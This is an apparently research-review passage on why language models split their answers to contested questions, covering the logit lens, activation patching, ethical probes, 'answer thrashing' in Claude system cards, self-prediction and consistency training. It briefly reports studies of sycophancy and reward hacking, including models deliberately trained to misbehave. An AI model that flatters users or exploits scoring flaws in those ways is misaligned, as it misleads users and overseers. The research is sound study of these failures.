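
*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared how wording affected the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, and combining several paraphrases improved its calibration very little. In the chat version, differences between paraphrases accounted for more of the variation in answers. A 60/40 split from an assistant may therefore reflect the question's wording more than the same split from its base model would. However, this comparison covers only one pair of older models and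 only questions with a correct answer.

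## Signs of conflict inside the network

Researchers can only test for internal conflict by looking inside the network and changing parts of it, because the conflict would be in the network's computation rather than in its answers.

### What counts as internal conflict

To show internal conflict, researchers have to identify two processes that are active in the same run and make different answers more likely. They also have to show that each process affects the output, by weakening or strengthening it and checking whether the answer changes in the expected direction.

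In the earlier example, one process added 2.41 to the log-odds of yes and another subtracted 2.00. Removing either would change the answers greatly. If a single process had added 0.41 instead, removing it would only make the split even.

| Intervention | Two opposing processes | One process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% yes | 60% yes |
| Remove the process that favours yes | 12% yes | 50% yes |
| Remove the process that favours no | 92% yes | No such process |

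Conflict requires both processes to be active in the same run. A model could instead alternate between them, reasoning from personal autonomy in some samples and from the sanctity of life in others. Each answer may then come from a single, unopposed process.

A prediction counts as a conflict between processes only if researchers can say what each process responds to. Otherwise nearly every prediction would count, because a network's logits are approximately a sum of contributions from hundreds of components, and for almost any prompt some of these raise the logit of "yes" while others lower it.

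A probe can't establish internal conflict by itself, because it may read information that the network never uses to produce its answer. Interventions can mislead too. If removing a component doesn't change the answer, the component may be irrelevant, or another one may have compensated for the loss.

### The logit lens

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies this total by a matrix, W_U, to get the logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

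The logit lens applies that final step early. If xₗ is the residual stream after layer l, then

Pₗ = softmax(W_U xₗ)

shows roughly what the network would predict if it stopped there. By repeating this at every layer, researchers can see where a prediction becomes confident or uncertain. The results are less reliable in early layers, because training only rewards the prediction that comes after the last one.

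### Biographies that contradict each other

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to study how models handle contradictory facts. They created SynWikiBio, a set of short Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For 1,000 of these people, they added a second biography that gives a different university or employer. For example, one biography says that Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm, while the other names the University of Ohfgrgr. The names are random strings that the models were unlikely to have seen before. Each begins with a different token, so the first token of the name in an answer shows which biography the answer follows.

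The researchers continued pretraining four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on all 3,000 biographies. They also trained a clean copy of each model on only the first biography of each person. The two copies of each model started from the same weights and learned about the same people, so differences between them should mostly come from the contradictions. The researchers then gave both copies prompts such as a biography of Cavalli that stops after "University of".

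In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the entropy of the lens prediction fell at the same rate in both copies through the middle layers. From layer 40, the clean copy's entropy continued to fall towards 0, while the conflicted copy's rose towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern in their last few layers.

Pham and colleagues interpret this as a model forming a prediction early, with the contradictory knowledge affecting it only near the end. But the entropy would also rise if a single learned process gave each university half the probability and wrote its result in the last layers. Determining whether two processes cause the uncertainty requires an intervention, because the lens shows only where it appears.

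### Switching from one fact to the other

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity in one run with activity from another run. The conflicted model gave the second biography's answer for about half of the 1,000 people, and Pham and colleagues tried to switch those answers to the first biography's. In one method, they took the output of an attention layer in the clean copy, which had not been trained on the second biography, and inserted it at the same place in the conflicted copy.

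They also intervened on individual attention heads. For each prompt, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer, then excluded any head that contributed strongly to both. This left an average of 7 to 14 specialised heads, depending on the model. They then either silenced the heads that favoured the current answer or multiplied by five the output of the heads that favoured the other answer.

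The table shows how often each intervention switched the answer to the intended fact. The "real" columns are for DynamicQA, Marjanović and colleagues' dataset of disputed and changing facts.

| Model | Patch one layer: invented | Patch one layer: real | Silence specialised heads: invented | Silence specialised heads: real | Amplify specialised heads: invented | Amplify specialised heads: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
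| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 14% | 67% | 41% | 98% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 43% | 84% | 41% | 99% | 73% |
| OPT 2.7B | 67% | 30% | 99% | 51% | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59% | 27% | 82% | 20% | 97% | 56% |

The silencing results for invented people are the best evidence of internal conflict. Silencing counted as a success only if the answer changed to the fact in the other biography, so when it worked, something else in the network must already have been supporting that fact. In three of the models, silencing all 30 of the top heads for the current answer, including those that supported both answers, succeeded only 43–48% of the time. Silencing just the specialised heads raised the success rate to 82–99%.

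These results nearly meet the criterion, but they have weaknesses. When two answers are nearly tied, a small disturbance can reverse them, so a high switching rate doesn't prove that the silenced heads had a large effect. As a control, the researchers patched randomly chosen heads, which switched the answer less often than patching the selected ones. However, they ran this control only on the real facts, and they ran no such control for silencing. Amplification is weaker evidence because multiplying a head's output by five shows that the head can determine the answer, but not that it has much influence at its normal strength.

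It is also unclear how separate the two processes are. Most of the top heads contributed to both answers, and the interventions left out the MLPs, which earlier research had linked to recalling facts. A single MLP could store both universities, with separate heads retrieving each name, and the processes would then compete when the network produces its answer.

### Why real facts were harder to switch

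Every intervention in the table worked less often on the real facts. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because the competing answers appeared in uncontrolled ways in the models' original training data. The network had fewer heads specialised for one answer, averaging 5 to 11 per prompt.

Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the researchers checked only the first token of the answer for the invented biographies but compared the whole name for the real facts. The real conflicts were partly artificial. The researchers created them by replacing the original fact with an alternative, and continued training the models on 2,000 passages from DynamicQA, half of them conflicting. The dataset also includes facts that nobody disputes.

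Pham and colleagues then searched for a mechanism that handles conflicts on any topic. In each model, they found between 5 and 27 heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. Patching these heads switched only 5–52% of the answers about invented people and 3–29% of those about real facts. They think it more likely that a separate circuit retrieves each fact and the circuit with the stronger signal determines the answer. They warn that their search was coarse and might have missed a shared mechanism.

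If they are right, researchers studying a model's answers about euthanasia would have to find the processes specific to that topic, rather than rely on a "conflict detector" that works on every question. This is likely to be much harder than finding two universities. A biography supports one of two names at a fixed position in the text. An answer about euthanasia may depend on consent, suffering, religious belief and the risk of abuse, and the same consideration can support yes in one case and no in another.

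The training was also unusual, because at least two of the models were trained on the same short biographies 20 to 40 times. This probably made each fact much more distinct than an opinion spread over millions of web pages. The study also used temperature 0 and didn't count repeated answers, so the link to a 60/40 split is inferred from the entropy. The study shows that contradictory texts can produce competing processes in small models, but not that they usually do so for opinions.

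### Probes for rules and consequences

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) looked for conflict over values by comparing how models represent several ethical theories, including deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, and utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. A model might give inconsistent answers about euthanasia because a rule against killing pushes it towards no, while the goal of relieving suffering pushes it towards yes.

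They trained probes on ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios sorted by theory. A probe reads the activations h at one layer and outputs

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function and w and b are numbers it learned from labelled examples. The researchers trained each probe on scenarios for one theory, then applied the deontology and utilitarianism probes to the same scenario, 90% of the way through the network. They calculated a conflict score from the two outputs, p_d and p_u:

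C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

Here c is each probe's confidence. If the deontology probe gives 0.1 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.9, both have a confidence of 0.8 and the score is 0.64. If the deontology probe gives 0.45 instead, its confidence is 0.1 and the score falls to 0.045. The formula is meant to pick out confident disagreement, but two probes that lean the same way can still score up to 0.125, as with outputs of 0.75 and 1.

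For each model, Xu and colleagues took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of conflict scores and generated ten responses to each at temperature 1.2. They then measured the entropy of the model's choices. Mistral 7B gave more varied answers to scenarios with high conflict scores, and the correlation between score and entropy was 0.362.

| Model | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
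| Mistral 7B | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |

The correlation of 0.362 means the conflict score accounts for about 13% of the variation in entropy. The share is probably smaller in ordinary scenarios, because comparing only the top and bottom quarters tends to produce a larger correlation than including the middle.

The researchers suggest that heavy alignment training may hide the effects of conflict in Llama 3.3 70B, which had a lower correlation than Mistral 7B. But Qwen2.5 7B had an even lower correlation, and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the results don't show that larger or more heavily trained models behave differently.

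### Why the correlation doesn't establish conflict

Difficult scenarios might cause both disagreement between the probes and varied answers. To see how much this could matter, let r_CE be the correlation between conflict and entropy, and let r_CD and r_ED be the correlations of each with difficulty. The correlation that remains after allowing for difficulty is

r = (r_CE − r_CD r_ED) / √((1 − r_CD²)(1 − r_ED²))

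If difficulty had a correlation of 0.4 with both, the original correlation of 0.362 would fall to 0.24. If both correlations were 0.6, it would fall to 0.003. Xu and colleagues did not measure these correlations and name doing so as a priority for further work.

The probes themselves have a more basic problem. Each was trained on scenarios from a single theory, so when probes for two theories are applied to the same scenario, it must be unlike the training data of at least one. The researchers found that probes often stayed confident on unfamiliar kinds of scenarios even when they were wrong. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe for commonsense morality was right about justice only 51% of the time, close to guessing. A high conflict score might therefore mean that one probe is confidently wrong.

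When the researchers rephrased scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. They conclude that the probes depend partly on how the benchmark words its examples. A scenario could therefore look like a moral conflict because its phrasing resembles acceptable examples from one theory and unacceptable examples from another.

In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues pushed the model's activations in the directions that the probes had learned, a technique called steering. This changed whether the model chose option A or option B but didn't make its ethical judgements more accurate. If the directions represented moral considerations, steering should have changed the model's response to those considerations regardless of the order of the options.

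The study therefore doesn't meet the criterion for internal conflict. Its subject is much closer to euthanasia than a fictional person's university is, but there is little evidence that its probes found two processes that affect moral answers. A failed steering experiment doesn't rule out such processes, because the probes may have found the wrong directions.

### A mathematics problem with two answers

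The most visible signs of conflict come from the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes "answer thrashing", in which a response repeatedly switches between two answers. In one case, the model was solving a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24 cm², but training had rewarded it for answering 48 because the answer key was wrong.

The model calculated 24 several times but kept writing 48. It noticed the mistake, tried to correct it, and wrote that a demon had possessed it. It then worked out 24 once more but gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with incorrect answer keys.

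Anthropic used an attribution graph to find out where the 48 came from. This kind of graph estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that often matches a recognisable concept, and researchers extract it with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything.

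Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Its description of the activations at one token in the problem statement included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Both methods suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer and that this memory competed with its calculation.

This case meets the criterion except for the intervention. The two processes have identifiable roles, since one recalls an answer and the other works it out, and they favour different numbers in the same response. But an attribution graph only estimates causes, and the system card doesn't report the result of suppressing the "say 48" feature. If the explanation is right, suppressing it should make the model settle on 24. The oracle's description could also be wrong, and the evidence for the calculation comes from the model's written reasoning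 rather than from its activations.

Thrashing also differs from a 60/40 split between samples. A model could thrash in every response and still give the memorised answer, 48, in 99 of 100 samples. Counting final answers would not reveal the internal conflict in such a model.

Something similar could happen with euthanasia if training rewarded one conclusion while the model's reasoning tended towards another. For example, if raters had preferred the conclusion that euthanasia is wrong, a model might argue that a dying patient's request should be decisive and then reach that conclusion anyway. But in the geometry problem, a short calculation gives a definite answer that contradicts the memorised one. Moral arguments rarely rule out a conclusion so clearly, so a model could often go from its reasoning to the rewarded conclusion without an obvious contradiction.

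### What later models showed

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revised the explanation. Thrashing also occurred without an incorrect answer key, such as when the model tried to write one variable name in code and produced another. Anthropic concluded that memorised sequences of text, not just memorised answers, can cause thrashing. Some cases therefore look less like a disagreement about what is true and more like a repeated slip of the tongue.

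Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.01% of training transcripts and was around 70% less frequent than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and completed the task, but occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case closer to a contested question. The model found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It wrote that 2/5 used more of the information in the problem, while 1/3 made the problem better defined. It switched between them 30 times before choosing one, and at one point put the odds at 50–50, or perhaps 55–45 "depending on my mood".

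Here the model had reasons for both answers, as it might for euthanasia, and the response shows no sign of a memorised answer that kept reappearing. A single process that compares arguments could reverse its verdict as the text raises new considerations, so the reversals don't mean that two processes were competing. Anthropic doesn't report an analysis of the network's activity for this response, so we can't tell from the transcript whether one process or two produced the reversals.

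Anthropic now tracks such behaviour as "sustained uncertainty", defined as at least ten changes of answer in a response. The rate exceeded 10% early in Opus 4.8's post-training but never exceeded 4% during Opus 5's. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports the lowest rate of any model measured. These rates are far higher than the 0.01% for thrashing in Mythos Preview. They come from different models, but the size of the gap suggests that most repeated changes of answer aren't thrashing.

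The system cards also report a score for "internal conflict", which another Claude model assigns by reading test conversations and looking for tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Anthropic found less conflict in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8, and more in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5. The score isn't evidence about the network's computation, because a model can write about being torn without having two opposing processes, or have such processes without mentioning them.

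Anthropic asked several of these models to choose between changes to their own circumstances and outcomes such as saving a user a few hours of work. It posed each choice 30 times, varying the wording and order. Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer 8% of the time, and no model did so more than 24% of the time. The corresponding figure in the euthanasia example is 40%. The results suggest that these models usually have a clear preference in such value-laden choices, but, as with thrashing, consistent answers don't rule out internal conflict.

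### Could such conflict be unpleasant?

Some of the thrashing transcripts contain what looks like distress, including capital letters and cries of frustration. Anthropic found that features related to panic, frustration and embarrassment about mistakes were active in some of them. These features are not specific to conflict, because the panic feature was also active in many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress, and the frustration feature was active when the model was stuck on an integral.

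Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of being stubborn, obstinate and outraged rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. The network therefore represents concepts related to anger during these episodes, but this doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a network might need the same representations to write angry text.

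When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6, the model said that thrashing was a plausible source of bad experience, if it has experiences. It compared thrashing to knowing the right answer but being unable to act on it. However, some of the interviewed instances had read drafts of the system card, and Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn about a model's perspective. Anthropic also says it is uncertain whether ideas such as welfare apply to Claude.

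Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1's responses were three to five times as likely to express distress when they changed answer many times. Only about 1% of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks, and the rest came from tasks that were hard to solve or check. Difficulty could therefore cause both the changes and the distress, much as it could explain the correlation in the study of ethical probes.

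## Tests that tell the explanations apart

All six explanations fit a 60/40 split in answers to one prompt, but they predict different results when someone changes the prompt or the network. Most of the tests below require only sending prompts. Intervening on activations also requires access to the network's weights, and retraining requires the training data and far more computing power.

### What each explanation predicts

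The table lists the tests roughly in order of how much work they take. Each entry assumes that only one explanation applies and that the model answers yes 60% of the time before the test. "Open" means the explanation makes no firm prediction.

| Test | Data conflict | Data diversity | Shallow preference | Calibrated uncertainty | Internal conflict | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
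| Repeat the prompt (does not discriminate) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 (does not discriminate) | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Reverse the options or reword the question | 60% | 60%, unless the wording suggests a speaker | Changes | 60% | Open | Changes if the wording fixes the meaning |
| Name a speaker or task | 60% | Moves to that speaker's rate | Open | Open | Open | Open |
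| Ask a second question that divides the same groups | Answers unrelated | Answers go together | Answers unrelated | Answers unrelated | Open | Answers unrelated |
| Strengthen the reasons for yes | Open | Usually rises | Little or erratic change | Rises | Usually rises | Open |
| Ask for a probability | Open | Varies between conversations | Varies with the wording | About 60% each time | Open | Near 0% or 100% once the meaning is clear |
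| Weaken one internal process | Open | Open | Open | Open | Shifts strongly away from the answer it favoured | Open |
| Retrain without the texts on one side | Nearly unanimous | Nearly unanimous | Open | Probably shifts | Open | Open |

Many entries are open because an account of the training texts, for example, doesn't settle how the network computes its answer.

The later tests depend on asking each prompt many times. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90% in the share of answers that take one side requires about 30 answers to each prompt, while detecting a rise from 60% to 70% requires about 350 (for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level). Repetition alone can't show which explanation is right, and neither can lowering the temperature, which only rescales the final logits.

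A model can give the same answer every time and still change it when the context changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They also scored each fact by how often the model answered related questions correctly. In a milder test with simulated peers, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. Related questions therefore revealed some differences in stability that repeating the same question had missed. Questions about euthanasia have no answer key, so researchers would have to check whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

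### Running the tests

Reversing the options is the easiest test that can tell the explanations apart. If how often the model says "yes" depends on where "yes" appears in the options, the original 60% may have nothing to do with euthanasia. Rewording the question gives results that are harder to interpret, because a paraphrase can change its meaning. For example, replacing "acceptable" with "permissible" makes some readers think of the law.

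Naming a speaker in the prompt is better for ruling out data diversity as the explanation than for establishing it. If the model's answers don't change when it is asked to reply as a hospital chaplain or a humanist columnist, the mixture of speakers in its training data is a poor explanation. A change is weaker evidence, because a capable model can play either role whatever caused the original split in its answers.

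A second question in the same conversation can show whether a choice of speaker also affects the answer when the prompt names no speaker. If the first question is about euthanasia, the second could be about state funding for religious schools. The two topics have little logical connection, but Catholics and humanists often disagree about both. If the two answers are correlated across many conversations, something like a choice of speaker is probably involved.

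Strengthening the reasons mainly tests for a shallow preference. The new details must make the case stronger, which researchers can check separately. Ajayi and colleagues, for example, dropped a ladder of outcomes if a judge model ranked its steps correctly in fewer than 95% of paired comparisons. With euthanasia, people disagree about how much each reason should count, so researchers can usually test only the direction of the change.

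A contested factual question allows a stricter test. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and is then given a study whose result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Its odds should rise from 1.5 to 4.5, or a probability of 82%. A rise to 99% would be in the right direction but much too large.

Researchers who ask a model for a probability should do so in separate conversations and with several wordings. They can also ask it what share of the public approves of euthanasia. If the model answers 60% to both questions, it may be reporting an estimate of public opinion as if it were a degree of belief.

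Intervening on a model's activations is the most direct test of internal conflict. When Pham and colleagues turned off the attention heads behind one answer, the model gave the other answer.

Retraining is the most expensive test, and its simplest version doesn't distinguish data conflict from data diversity. If researchers remove every text that opposes euthanasia, the model's answers should become nearly unanimous whether or not cues separated the two sides. The model would also lose arguments that a well-calibrated model would take into account. Swapping opinions between kinds of speaker, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would be more informative.

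### Three invented models

Suppose three models all answer yes to the euthanasia question 60% of the time. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The speaker-sensitive model answers yes to euthanasia 90% of the time as a humanist columnist and 10% of the time as a hospital chaplain. If a mix of these two speakers produced the original 60% yes rate, the columnist must have a weight of 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.60. Suppose the columnist also opposes state funding for religious schools 90% of the time and the chaplain opposes it 10% of the time. Then, when nobody names a speaker, the model's answers should oppose funding in 85% of conversations where it has already answered yes to euthanasia and 22.5% of those where it has answered no.

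If the observed rates are close to these rates, we can conclude that a choice between speaker-like patterns explains much of the split. If the rate is 60% after both answers, the model can imitate the speakers, but imitation probably doesn't explain its default answers. Neither result shows that the patterns came from pretraining or that the network has a separate component for each speaker.

**The order-following model** answers yes 60% of the time when "yes" comes first and 40% when it comes second. The position of the word accounts for the whole lean, so the original 60% is no evidence that the model favours euthanasia. Reasons can still affect its answers. If a stronger case added 1.5 to the log-odds of yes, the rates would rise to 87% and 75%, and the model would favour yes in either order. The 50% average on the original question doesn't show that the model is neutral either, because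 it might have chosen "it depends" if the prompt had allowed it.

**The steady model** gives a probability of about 60% in every conversation, however the question is worded. The figure rises to 80% for a dying patient in constant pain who has repeatedly asked to die, and falls to 35% when the patient's consent is doubtful. Adding the hospital's name to the prompt doesn't change the figure. When asked about public opinion, the model estimates that 72% of people approve.

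These results count strongly against a shallow preference. They also suggest that the 60% works somewhat like a degree of belief and isn't just the model's estimate of public opinion. They don't show that 60% is the right degree of belief, since a model that started at 90% could respond to the same reasons just as sensibly. The results also don't rule out contradictory training texts or competing internal processes, either of which could produce a steady 60%.

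### Can a model predict its own answers?

Asking a model why it gives both answers would be much simpler, but that only helps if the model has some knowledge of its own behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*. They described a prompt to a model and asked about the answer it would give, such as whether it would be an even number or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They then ran the prompt separately and compared the model's predictions with its actual answers.

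Without training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common result. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether the models used anything beyond these examples, Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same kind of facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%.

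Another experiment tested whether models can predict how often their answers will have a given feature. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. On a task like this, the average gap between Llama's predictions and its real answers fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training. For a model trained on another model's behaviour, it fell only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely result, so they did not directly show how often the alternatives occurred. A trained model might therefore be able to predict its own 60/40 split, although Llama improved less on some other features of its answers.

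The models did no better than simple guessing when predicting features of their own long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. A model may therefore give a useful forecast of its one-word verdict but not of the conclusion it would reach in an essay.

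*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports no evidence of introspection about linguistic knowledge. It also argues that a model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can because the two models differ, rather than because it introspects. Binder and colleagues' test in both directions shows that this advantage isn't due to one model being better at the task, but it doesn't rule out that each model's guesses simply resemble its own behaviour.

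Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it again to predict itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The earlier doubt remains, because the training may have changed its predictions in the same way as its answers. That would be enough to make the predictions useful, but it wouldn't mean that the model could explain why it gives opposite answers.

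### Sampling at 60% without being able to say so

A model can produce answers at a stable rate and still be unable to report that rate. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The training included both sequences of flips and the stated probability for half the coins, but only the flips for the other half.

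The model learned to generate flips for coins in the second half, but it couldn't state their probabilities. On 40 of these coins, its stated probabilities had an R² of −0.23 against its own flips. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means the stated probabilities were less accurate than giving the average for every coin.

The researchers then rewarded the model for statements that predicted its own flips. R² rose to 0.65 on those 40 coins and reached 0.64 on ten others left out of this training. A second model, which had seen the true probabilities of all the coins except those ten, reached 0.62 on them. Rewarding the model for agreeing with its own behaviour therefore taught it about as much as showing it the true probabilities.

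In the probability test, a model that can't consistently report 60% may still have a stable tendency to answer yes 60% of the time. And if training has taught it to report 60%, that number may describe how often it answers yes rather than how strongly it believes that euthanasia is acceptable.

Models' reports about their own values may be similarly unreliable. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that earlier studies found models often describe themselves as having well-aligned traits but don't reliably behave accordingly.

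### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also try to train the inconsistency away. *Position* describes a general method in which they sample an answer to each of two related prompts and give the pair a score φ, which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. They then train the model to raise the average score.

Suppose the two prompts are the same question about euthanasia and the answers are consistent only if they match. With a probability p of yes, the average score is

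E[φ] = −2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 the score is −0.48, and it reaches its maximum of 0 when p is 0 or 1. The slope is 4p − 2, which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below 0.5. Training on this score alone would therefore turn a 60% majority for yes into a unanimous yes, and a model that started at 40% yes would end at a unanimous no, regardless of the reasons for either answer.

If the two prompts list the options in different orders, training first moves the order-following model's rates of 60% and 40% to 50%. Small random differences then decide whether the model ends up always saying yes or always saying no. The result would look like a firm opinion, even though the model didn't lean either way before training.

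Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained only on consistency could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, as it would if it answered every contested question with "it depends". They propose combining the consistency score with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. They don't argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

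### Removing the effect of a cue

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower method against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, they paired an ordinary question with a version in which the user favoured a wrong answer. They used two kinds of training:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) takes the model's answer to the ordinary question and trains the model to give the same answer to the version with the user's opinion.
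- Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to have similar internal activations for both versions, by reducing the squared distance between them on the part of the prompt that the versions share.

Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with BCT, but its increase to 86.7% with ACT was too small to distinguish from noise. Accuracy on ordinary exam questions rose slightly for Gemma but fell for Gemini, from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and to 87.8% with ACT.

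BCT wouldn't necessarily remove a 60/40 split. Suppose researchers sample many answers to the plain euthanasia question, 60% of them yes, and train the model to give these answers when the user states an opinion. The training uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, so the loss is lowest when the model still says yes 60% of the time. The user's opinion would no longer affect how often the model says yes, but the model would still give different answers when asked repeatedly. If the researchers instead generated the target answers at temperature 0, every target would be yes, and the training would push the model towards always saying yes.

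### Cause or expression?

Irpan and colleagues also measured how training changed the network's internal activations. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the model's answers to the two versions of the prompt became more alike, but its activations moved further apart. ACT brought the activations closer together but barely reduced the loss that BCT minimises. A model can therefore give matching answers without computing them in the same way. This doesn't prove that the original tendency to agree with users was still there, because the activations could have moved apart for other reasons.

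The *Self-CTRL* study shows even more clearly that a model's statements and behaviour can be brought into agreement by changing either one. In a second experiment, Pres and colleagues had a model state a rule for handling certain requests, then compared the rule with its responses. When they trained the statements, another model's success in predicting refusals from the rules rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour instead, the failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. For the euthanasia question, training the statements might lead the model to report its 60/40 split accurately without changing the split. Training the behaviour might make every answer fit a stated position, without showing that the position was well founded.

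Consistency training can also strengthen a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Sycophancy decreased in only 25% of 174 runs, while reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, decreased in 63% of 175. With ACT, sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

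These results may conflict with the earlier ones because the studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues used models that usually answered well when the user gave no opinion, so training spread good answers to more prompts. Africa and Mani used models that were already systematically sycophantic, so the answers they trained toward were often sycophantic too. Similarly, consistency training could make a model more one-sided on euthanasia if it started with a stable but poorly supported lean.

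Some of the improvements didn't depend on consistency. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their own answers without comparing or selecting them. Reward hacking still decreased in 70% of runs, while average sycophancy hardly changed. If a 60/40 split disappears after consistency training, researchers need a similar control before they can attribute the change to the demand for consistency.

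Repeating the earlier tests on the trained model could show whether the cause has gone too. If the speaker-sensitive model now always says yes to the plain question but still says yes only 10% of the time when answering as a chaplain, the training has probably changed which speaker it adopts by default but not its ability to answer as either one. For the order-following model, the equivalent test would use option labels and wordings that the training didn't include. If the old bias returned, the training had only hidden it on familiar prompts.
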